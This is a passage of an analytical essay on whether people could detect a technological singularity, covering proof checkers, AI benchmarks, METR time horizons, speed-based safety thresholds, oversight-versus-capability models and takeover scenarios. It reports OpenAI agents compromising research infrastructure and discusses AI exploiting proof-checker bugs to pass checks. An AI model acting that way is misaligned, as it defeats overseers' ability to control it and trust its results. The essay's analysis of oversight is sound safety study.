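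If growth had kept following the formula, population would have doubled between ten-yearly censuses from about 2007, and the totals would have been badly out of date by the time anyone published them. A limit that took hold after that would have been much harder to recognize. In the earlier worked example, technology passes the human-pace threshold at a growth rate of 2.8 a year, more than a hundred times the fastest that world population has ever grown. The speed cap in that example takes hold only four months before the date of infinity, whereas population stopped following its hyperbola half a century before its own date.

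## Measuring change after people stop following it

World population never grew too fast for people to count, so its history can't test premise 3, that people cannot distinguish between speeds above the human-pace threshold. A car's rev counter is a better test. Nobody can see each turn of an engine running at 6,000 revolutions a minute, but any driver can read the number and notice when it rises to 7,000. If technology had a similar gauge, people could measure how fast it was changing long after they could no longer follow the changes themselves.

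In the earlier worked example, people lose track of the growth rate at 2.8 a year. Suppose they also have an instrument that reads up to 28. The asymptotic path and the speed-capped path separate in year 2.5, when both have a growth rate of 5.6. Five weeks later, the instrument reads 7.8 on the asymptotic path and still 5.6 on the capped path. The asymptotic path exceeds the instrument's range in year 2.79, after more than three months in which the readings differ between the two paths. Without the instrument, people would have recorded "above 2.8" throughout those months on either path.

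Premise 3 therefore requires both that people can't follow fast change and that their instruments fail at about the same speed of change as people do.

### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and came without a paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Reading it at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about eight years, not counting time to think about it.

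Checking it took about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four criteria. They correspond to four questions that, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the proof came out:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
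- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not some other?
- Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Experts had already vetted the formal statement, because it was part of Mathlib, the community's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved the library's statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

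People didn't have to follow the argument, but they did have to understand the statement and have good reason to trust the checkers. The statement and the final step that proves it take up two of the 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code. Similarly, drivers reading a rev counter need to know what a revolution is and that the counter works, but not how the engine burns fuel.

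Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. At five seconds a line, someone could read it in thirteen working days. The edition meant for readers is four times as long, though, so fewer lines don't necessarily make a proof easier to follow.

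### Correctness without understanding

A Lean certificate establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. But Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that the formal statement may not mean what its reader thinks it means. The Lean proof may also have little in common with the written proof it accompanies. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written one. This problem could not arise with Alpöge's proof, which had no written version.

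The checks also don't show why the theorem is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." On the day of the release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last. Rubinstein's own guide to the proof, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by its second draft. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

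*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) explains why mathematicians care about the difference. Niels Abel proved that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of an equation's roots to show which equations can be solved in radicals. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas changed algebra. A computer could have certified both proofs without detecting that difference.

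De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them understanding. By that definition, mathematicians don't have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis yet. But they now know that it is true, which they didn't know on 19 November. People can therefore learn facts from a process they don't understand, so premise 3 still fails under their definition.

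Proof checkers confirm that a theorem is correct, but they don't measure how much progress it represents. Someone has to judge that before we can measure how fast mathematics is advancing. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October 2026 Tao thought people and AI together might make further progress on the Riemann hypothesis around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Dividing 24 years by five weeks gives a ratio of about 250, but this only measures how surprised one expert was.

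Automatic measures of a proof's content are still crude. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, used software to estimate how many fields the proof draws on. The online map also assigns each file to a field, but its assignments match a language model's only about half the time. Alpöge said the written argument was more than 250,000 pages long, and people believed this for a few days until Alpöge admitted it was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure was 60,000. Anyone could check the length of the Lean code by downloading it and counting the lines.

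### Tests with a top mark

Most people's idea of AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests. Two well-known ones are Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Both have a fixed list of questions with known answers, so both have a maximum score. A perfect score is a censored observation, like a reading of 150 kilograms on the bathroom scale that stops there.

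Scores become uninformative well before they reach the maximum. Two series of models might take a 300-question exam, both starting with even odds of getting a question right. The odds double every quarter in one series, while in the other they double in the first quarter, quadruple in the second, rise eightfold in the third, and so on.

| Quarter | Odds, steady progress | Right answers | Odds, accelerating progress | Right answers |
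|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 240 | 8 | 267 |
| 3 | 8 | 267 | 64 | 295 |
| 4 | 16 | 282 | 1,024 | 300 |
| 8 | 256 | 299 | 69 billion | 300 |

During the first year, the exam easily separates the two series. After two years, their expected scores differ by one question, although the odds differ by a factor of more than 250 million.

Saturation can mislead people in a way that simple censoring doesn't, because saturated scores look like ordinary measurements. An observer who writes "above 2.8" knows that something is missing, but anyone who plots exam scores of 240, 267 and 282 will see an S-curve levelling off at a ceiling, even though the exam sets that ceiling. If the answer key has mistakes, the ceiling can even be below 100%, since a model that is right about everything will lose marks wherever the key is wrong.

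Lewis, who objects that AI capability has no proper scale, grants that benchmarks can usually rank models. But a ranking alone can't show which outcome is happening, because each new model is better than the last whether capability follows a logistic, an exponential or a hyperbolic curve.

### Timing people to measure machines

METR's time horizon, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was partly a way around the problem of tests having a maximum score. It measures AI ability in hours of human work, which have no maximum, so the scale can continue as long as somebody can find longer tasks.

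Finding long enough tasks has been difficult. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon", and by May METR had also warned about horizons above 16 hours. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the horizon on the November update's longer tasks at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

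These figures imply a limit on the method, because timing a person on a week-long task takes at least a week. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 3.6 months of full-time work in early 2028. From then on, the horizon will at least double in the time one person takes to finish a task of that length. METR could split tasks among teams, but teams add delays of their own. It could also rely on estimates of how long tasks would take, but these would come from people who had never done anything so long under test conditions.

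So this instrument does fail for a reason connected with human pace, as premise 3 requires. It measures in human working hours, and people can't calibrate it fast enough.

### New instruments and who builds them

When models saturate one test, evaluators can build another. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that ran the study. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities, so the test can still measure plenty of improvement. But its highest mark is that human standard. Once a model meets it, the test can show only that the model is at least as good as an Epoch employee.

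Tests scored in physical units stay useful for longer. For example, a model can be asked to make a program run faster and scored on the running time, even if no person has made it run that fast. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks whose results a computer can check. A main reason was its performance on a task of this kind, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. People can time a program without understanding how it works, and can keep measuring improvements until the running time reaches a physical minimum.

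METR also relied on a questionnaire answered by Anthropic and an interview with a researcher there. Based on these and the test results, METR was uncertain but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. Its observations dated from 23 September, and it published them 47 days later, on 9 November. That delay matters little when the trend doubles every few months. Under the speed cap in the worked example, where technology doubles every 45 days, the result would be a full doubling out of date when published.

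A more worrying objection is that AI increasingly builds and runs the instruments. Rubinstein used Claude Code, an Anthropic programming agent, to run his check of a proof that Claude had helped find. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's proof checkers during 2026. Some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unprompted, but he wanted a checker that could rule it out, so he asked Claude to write one that would justify each of its steps in set theory. The checker was too slow, but part of the work became a separate tool.

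The objection is weak for proofs. Breitner's later checker, one of those that accepted the Riemann proof, comes with a proof that it can never accept a false one, assuming set theory is consistent. It also doesn't matter who typed the commands if strangers on other computers get the same result. People have to read only the statement, the rules of the logic and a small amount of code.

The objection is much stronger for instruments without such a guarantee. No theorem shows that a set of programming tasks measures research ability. If an AI wrote the tasks, graded the answers and summarized the results, people would need some other way to tell whether the grades were valid. AI had not taken over all this work by November 2026, when METR's staff did not find the AI-designed evaluations useful and, as Newsroom America reports, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.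 People still have to do much of the work, which keeps the instruments trustworthy but limits how quickly anyone can replace them.

AI can also extend what people can check. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, several people had written to Vakil with problems that AI models had helped them find. A reader can check a complaint about one step without first reading the rest of the proof, so this help doesn't require much trust.

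### Speed as a tripwire

Some companies and forecasters have defined danger points by the measured speed of change, which assumes that people will still be able to measure it when it matters. Developers rewrite their safety policies often, so each threshold needs a date.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set two alternative thresholds for its highest level of AI self-improvement. One was a superhuman research agent. The other was a "generational" improvement in models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

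Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 measured AI progress in effective training compute, which counts gains from better algorithms as if they came from more computing power. One of its thresholds was a year in which the world's most capable model gained as much effective compute as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put the average gain at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold. The corresponding continuous growth rates are about 3.6 and 7.1 a year.

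A 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues, summarized by Li and colleagues, describes an intelligence explosion as AI-driven AI progress that speeds up so much that years of advances happen within months. This description covers a wide range of speeds. Two years of progress in six months is a fourfold speed-up, five years in six months is tenfold, and five years in two months is thirtyfold. It also requires that AI itself drive the progress, which can't be tested by measuring speed alone.

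The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a progress multiplier in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The multiplier is the ratio of a company's algorithmic progress with AI to the progress it would make without AI. In its supporting forecasts, the group assigned a multiplier of about 5 to AI that could replace a company's best programmers, and about 25 to AI that could replace its best researchers.

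| Threshold | What it measures | Baseline | What crossing it would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Time between generations of models | Pace in 2024 | Steady growth, or a cap below five times the 2024 pace |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Effective training compute gained in a year | Average for 2018–2024 | Steady growth, or a cap below twice the average |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI progress that AI itself drives | Ordinary pace of AI progress | Steady growth, or a cap below several times that pace |
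| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Algorithmic progress with AI | The same company without AI | That people alone are producing the progress |

None of the four separates an asymptotic approach from a speed cap above the threshold.

### Faster than what?

A measured speedup can depend on the baseline. Suppose AI doubles what a company's researchers discover in a week, but discoveries have become twice as hard to make. The multiplier relative to the same company without AI is 2, but progress runs at its historical pace. A company that didn't use AI but had enough extra chips and staff could double its historical pace with a multiplier of 1. Comparisons with history are therefore better evidence about the shape of the growth curve, while comparisons with an imagined company without AI are better evidence about what drives it. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the historical rate, is a comparison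 with history.

A company without AI is also becoming harder to observe. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The comparison is clean, but its baseline is people using an AI that was itself new in February, rather than people working without AI.

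Evaluators could link such comparisons in a chain, as statisticians do with price indexes. If Opus 4.6 had made people twice as fast as they were without AI, the total for Fable 5 would be 3.6. However, the errors would multiply too. If each comparison were typically off by 20% either way, a chain of ten would typically be off by a factor of about 1.8, as large as the effect in the pilot. Measuring speed-up in active human time also causes a problem. Someone who types one instruction and leaves has used about a minute of active time, so the measured speed-up is enormous, even though the machine may have worked all night. As the human share of the work falls towards zero, the measured speed-up goes to infinity for that reason alone.

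### How late a tripwire can be

Even a perfect measure of the growth rate may give only a short warning. On a hyperbola, the time left before the curve reaches infinity is 1/(εg), where g is the growth rate, so when growth is m times as fast as at the start, 1/m of the original time is left. The table applies this to Li and colleagues' illustration, in which ε is 0.39 and the curve reaches infinity 16.65 months after the start.

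| Growth rate, compared with the start | Reached after | Time left | Level, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 6 times |
| Five times | 13.3 months | 3.3 months | 62 times |
| Ten times | 15 months | 1.7 months | about 370 times |

On this curve, growth doesn't reach twice its starting rate until half the time has passed. OpenAI's condition that a fivefold pace last for several months is a reasonable guard against false alarms, but meeting it would use up most or all of the 3.3 months left. If growth were capped at six times its starting rate, the company would have plenty of time to confirm the pace.

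Averaging over a year causes a similar delay. If people applied Anthropic's rule to this curve, with the starting rate as the baseline, the momentary rate would reach twice the baseline with 8.3 months left, but the past year's average would not reach it until 3.7 months were left. The policy also counted projected growth, which could give an earlier warning but would bring back the problems of extrapolating a curve.

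These times shrink further if ε is larger, and a delay in the feedback would lengthen them a good deal.

Some decisions require accurate measurement only near a threshold. Ord lists "speed limits on capability increase per month" among possible restrictions on AI that improves itself. A police officer enforcing a limit of 50 kilometres an hour needs a device that is accurate around 50, and it matters little whether the device can tell 300 from 400. The same is true of a limit on AI progress, provided that governments set it within the range their instruments can measure and find a unit that companies can't easily game. If the limit held, people would also know the maximum speed of progress in advance, because they would have chosen it.

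## Signs of displacement other than speed

Displacement depends on who does the work of developing technology and who makes the decisions, so even a perfect measure of speed could fail to show it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) defines the singularity as a state in which the economy and civilization no longer need human input, regardless of how fast they change. Growiec and Prettner expect output to grow by perhaps 20 to 30% a year after that, in line with the historical growth of computing hardware. This is roughly ten times as fast as the world economy has usually grown, but less than a tenth of the growth rate at which people lost track of technology in the earlier worked example. At that rate, machines could take over the whole economy without setting off an alarm based on speed.

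### Overtaking people at a steady pace

Sandberg's simplest model of a takeover involves no acceleration. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X, and machine intelligence rises in a straight line:

Y = a + bt

Suppose human ability stays at 100 points, while machine ability starts at 20 and rises by 2 points a year. Machines match people after 40 years. Over that time, their growth rate falls from 10% a year to 2%, so people watching for a rising growth rate would not see one before machines overtook them.

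The takeover could still come as a surprise. Sandberg lets the apparent intelligence of machines grow as e^(a+bt) to reproduce the sudden leap in Yudkowsky's sketch of AI progress. In a milder version, where apparent intelligence is multiplied by e (about 2.7) for every 10 points gained, machines would seem to have less than 2% of human intelligence in year 20, about 14% in year 30 and more than seven times human intelligence in year 50.

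Sandberg adds that a machine's ability to affect the world might rise just as steeply. In that case the jump near the human level would be real, and displacement could be abrupt even though the machines had improved by the same amount every year.

The model covers what machines can do but not what people let them do. Growiec and Prettner give an economic reason to expect people to hand over decisions as well as work. A firm that lets AI decide can cut costs and act faster, and competitors that prefer to keep people in charge may have to follow or lose their customers. This can happen even if nobody wants the overall result and the AI isn't hostile. A government could remove the pressure by requiring every firm to keep people in charge, but Growiec and Prettner doubt that the rule would last, because anyone who broke it would gain so much.

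### Whether oversight keeps pace

People might stay in control of machines more capable than themselves if their means of overseeing those machines improved quickly enough. Li and colleagues model this as a race. A company assigns a share θ of its AI workforce to oversight, which includes alignment and monitoring, and the rest to making AI more capable. With A for capability and S for oversight, the equations are

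dA/dt = cA^(1−β) × ((1−θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = c_S S^(1−β_S) × (θkA)^(λ_S)

As before, λ measures how much a larger workforce helps and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Oversight has its own versions of both, λ_S and β_S, and c_S sets its initial pace. Capability grows toward infinity if its exponent, ε = λ − β, is positive. Oversight's exponent is ε_S = λ_S − β_S.

If θ is fixed and capability grows toward infinity, the ratio S/A falls to zero when ε_S is smaller than ε and rises without limit when ε_S is larger. Suppose ε is 0.39, as in the earlier illustration, and oversight gains as much as capability from extra workers (λ_S = 1.40), but its problems get harder slightly faster (β_S = 1.10 instead of 1.01). Then ε_S is 0.30, and the ratio falls to zero whether the company devotes 10% or 90% of its AI workforce to oversight. The share affects how long this takes, but it affects the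 final ratio only if the two exponents are exactly equal.

Whether growth has an asymptote therefore doesn't determine whether oversight keeps up. A company could remove the asymptote by moving more and more of its AI workforce away from capability research. With Li and colleagues' illustrative values, growth would become exponential instead of hyperbolic if the company diverted 47% of that workforce by the time capability had grown tenfold, and 85% by the time it had grown a thousandfold.

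Li and colleagues then give an example in which this succeeds and oversight still falls behind. They set λ to 2 and β to 1, and the company moves just enough of its workforce to oversight so that capability grows as e^t. For oversight, λ_S is 1 and β_S is 2. In the table, capability and oversight both start at 1.

| Time | AI workforce on oversight | Capability, A | Oversight, S | S/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
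| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 63% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 92% | 148 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 22,026 | 208 | 0.009 |

Almost the whole workforce ends up working on oversight, but the problems get harder so quickly that S grows only about as fast as the square root of A.

Li and colleagues caution that they are assuming S/A measures whether oversight is adequate, and that their model doesn't show safety spending to be useless. A low ratio might be harmless where checking work is much easier than doing it. For example, the programs that checked and accepted the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis were tiny compared with the AI that helped to write it. A high ratio could also be misleading, because AI does the oversight in this model, and AI systems might oversee each other very well without any human involvement.

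### Jobs, productivity and wages

In his 1998 replies to Hanson's symposium, Vinge suggested some symptoms to watch for. One was lasting technological unemployment, in which jobs disappear instead of moving to other industries. Another was that the most effective research organizations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Both concern whether people are still needed, so an observer could look for them at any speed of change.

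The American job market in 2025 somewhat resembled the first symptom. Fortune (2026) reported that employers added only 181,000 jobs that year, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, although the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. But weak hiring isn't the same as unemployment, and a single year can't show that the weakness will last. Such evidence also arrives slowly. Official statistics had put the 2025 gain at 584,000 until a revision in February 2026.

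The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic set of tests in a paper that he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. As Hanson describes in *Failed Singularity Model*, Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant supply of labour, technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year, and an elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital of 1.25. Because this elasticity is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on capital as it gets cheaper relative to labour. Economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

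Capital's share of income rises slowly relative to the growth in capital. In a simplified version with one kind of capital, which starts with a third of all income, a tenfold increase in effective capital per worker raises capital's share to 44%, a thousandfold increase raises it to 67%, and a millionfold increase raises it to 89%.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with data. Four of them failed.

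| Variable | Prediction | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Price of capital goods | Falls quickly | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rises | Falling slowly |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising, but roughly a century away |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises until it dominates | Rising, but over a century away |

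In this model, pay rises faster and faster even as the world needs workers less and less. People's share of income shrinks, but total income grows quickly enough to more than make up for it, so anyone who looked only at wages would see an economic boom.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade, according to Fortune. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes the optimistic interpretation of this growth. Productivity is output per hour worked, so it can rise when output grows or hours fall. The acceleration of the 1990s came from rising output, while the recent one has come from falling hours, as in the slump of 2009.

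This is a fair objection to talk of a boom, but it points toward displacement, since machines that replaced workers would reduce hours worked while output held up. Layoffs for ordinary reasons can have the same effect for a while, so the figures don't show which is happening.

Capital's share of income is more relevant to displacement, and it has hardly moved. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, tracked labour's share of American business income up to early 2026 and found that the fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet". It excluded taxes on production and imports from total income because firms can't pay that money to workers or investors. Otherwise, the recent surge in customs duties would make labour's share look smaller, and someone might mistake the effect of tariffs for that of automation.

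Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows a set of indicators based on Nordhaus's, including how easily capital can replace labour. An earlier version warned that signs consistent with explosive growth don't prove that it is coming. They are even weaker evidence of who is in control. People own capital, so capital's share of income could reach 90% while its owners made every important decision, or stay at a third while they did whatever their software recommended.

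### AI's share of research work

The most direct evidence of displacement should come from research organizations. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked. If running time were the same as work, AI would be doing about three-quarters of OpenAI's research.

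An hour of agent work isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, since an agent might take eight hours over something a person could do in one, or the reverse. The average also hides large differences between researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that a few seemed comfortable running many agents while most used them more sparingly. OpenAI's own report cautions that the company had much more computing power than in 2025, which could by itself explain some of the rise in experiments per researcher. OpenAI also expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and if so, people could do 1% of the work and still determine how fast it went.

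Agents also needed a good deal of help. In the six months before the September report, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported a 46% success rate on delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. Performance varied with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

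These figures suggest that Vinge's shortage of skilled people now affects different skills. One team stopped holding office hours for OpenAI researchers because so many of them now take their technical problems to agents. Troubleshooting expertise has become less scarce, but people who can choose a research direction are still scarce.

It is harder to tell whether AI was also starting to make those choices. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. But it measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and stating a decision takes few of them. "Drop this project" is three words long, while the code for the project might run to thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a small share of the tokens even if agents made most of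 the plans.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The best evidence is a recent pause. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it restricted its Astra model further, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by another 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of the freed capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. People could still stop a particular line of work, but doing so barely reduced total computing use.

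A more direct test would be to send all of a laboratory's researchers on holiday for two weeks and measure how much progress slows. If it continued at nearly the same rate, the researchers would no longer be doing much of the work that drove it. Two weeks might be too short to show the value of decisions they make only a few times a year. No company has published such an experiment, although records from ordinary holidays might provide a rough version.

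### Approving what nobody can assess

People could keep every formal power and still lose control. An official might have to approve each change that an AI system proposes to a power grid. If 1,000 proposals arrive in an eight-hour day, the official has about 29 seconds for each and will probably sign them all. An organization chart would show a human in charge, but the grid would develop in much the same way if approval were automatic, so the official has been displaced by the definition used here. Similarly, British monarchs still give assent to every Act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708.

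The organization could test whether its officials were assessing anything by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones. An official who catches half of all serious flaws would miss ten in a row less than once in a thousand attempts, so one who approves ten flawed proposals in a row almost certainly catches fewer than half. The test is limited because people can plant only flaws they understand. An official might catch all of those and still miss a flaw that no person could have devised.

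Approval can still be meaningful when the people giving it don't understand the proposal. Mathematicians might accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without following its argument, but reject it if a checker found an error. Similarly, an official who can't judge a proposal in advance may be able to judge its results and shut the system down if the power fails. The official then has real influence, as long as the damage is visible and someone can still reverse it.

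### Comfort without influence

Displacement might also be pleasant. In cornucopia, the best outcome that Growiec and Prettner consider, an AI system whose goals match human flourishing runs a fully automated, fast-growing economy, and people can no longer interfere with what it does. Measures of income, health and public opinion would all look excellent, much as wages do in Nordhaus's model, but people could not tell from them who was in control.

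People in such a world might still have influence. If the system served their wishes, those wishes would shape the course of technology even though nobody worked or made decisions. Their influence depends on whether the system would respond if they changed their minds. If most of them came to prefer slower change or fewer machines, a system that served their current wishes would adjust, but one that followed an earlier idea of what was good for them would carry on.

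People could test for displacement on a small scale, without measuring growth rates, by asking for something the system had not planned and seeing whether they got it. But they would learn little from small requests if the system granted those and refused large ones. The test would also fail if machines shaped what people wanted. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes this possibility as part of "gradual disempowerment", a scenario Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025 in which no single event marks the loss of control. AI first replaces people in economic roles. It also comes to produce much of the culture, possibly exploiting human weaknesses, and governments end up running effectively without democratic participation.

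Jedlička doubts that societies would drift into this without resisting. He argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people's tendency to notice what is happening, organize and push back. His objection is a good one. Resistance would also help people tell whether they had been displaced, because if a protest movement or a new law changed the course of technology, they evidently still had influence over it.

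But Jedlička also stresses that people act on their interpretation of a situation, which can be wrong. Customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people might revolt against machines that were still under human control, or feel no need to resist machines that had already escaped it.

### When nobody is left to ask

Growiec and Prettner distinguish outcomes in which people survive an AI takeover from those in which they die out, immediately or later. Extinction would be the most complete form of displacement, and it would leave no people to carry out these tests. Anyone who asks which outcome they are in can therefore rule out that humans have already died out, but can't rule out any other kind of displacement.

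Suppose that before a singularity someone gives a 60% chance to people staying in charge, 30% to people being displaced but surviving, and 10% to immediate extinction. If that person is still alive afterwards, immediate extinction is ruled out and the other two chances rise to 67% and 33%. The odds between those two are still two to one, because people survive in both cases and so survival doesn't help tell them apart.

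Survival is also weak evidence about what comes later. Growiec and Prettner point out that the risk could build up unnoticed, or that an AI system might turn against people only after it had acquired a new capability. If one world were safe and another had a 2% chance of extinction every year, people in the dangerous world would have an 82% chance of surviving the first ten years. Someone who started with even odds of being in either world and survived those ten years should still give a 45% chance to being in the dangerous one.
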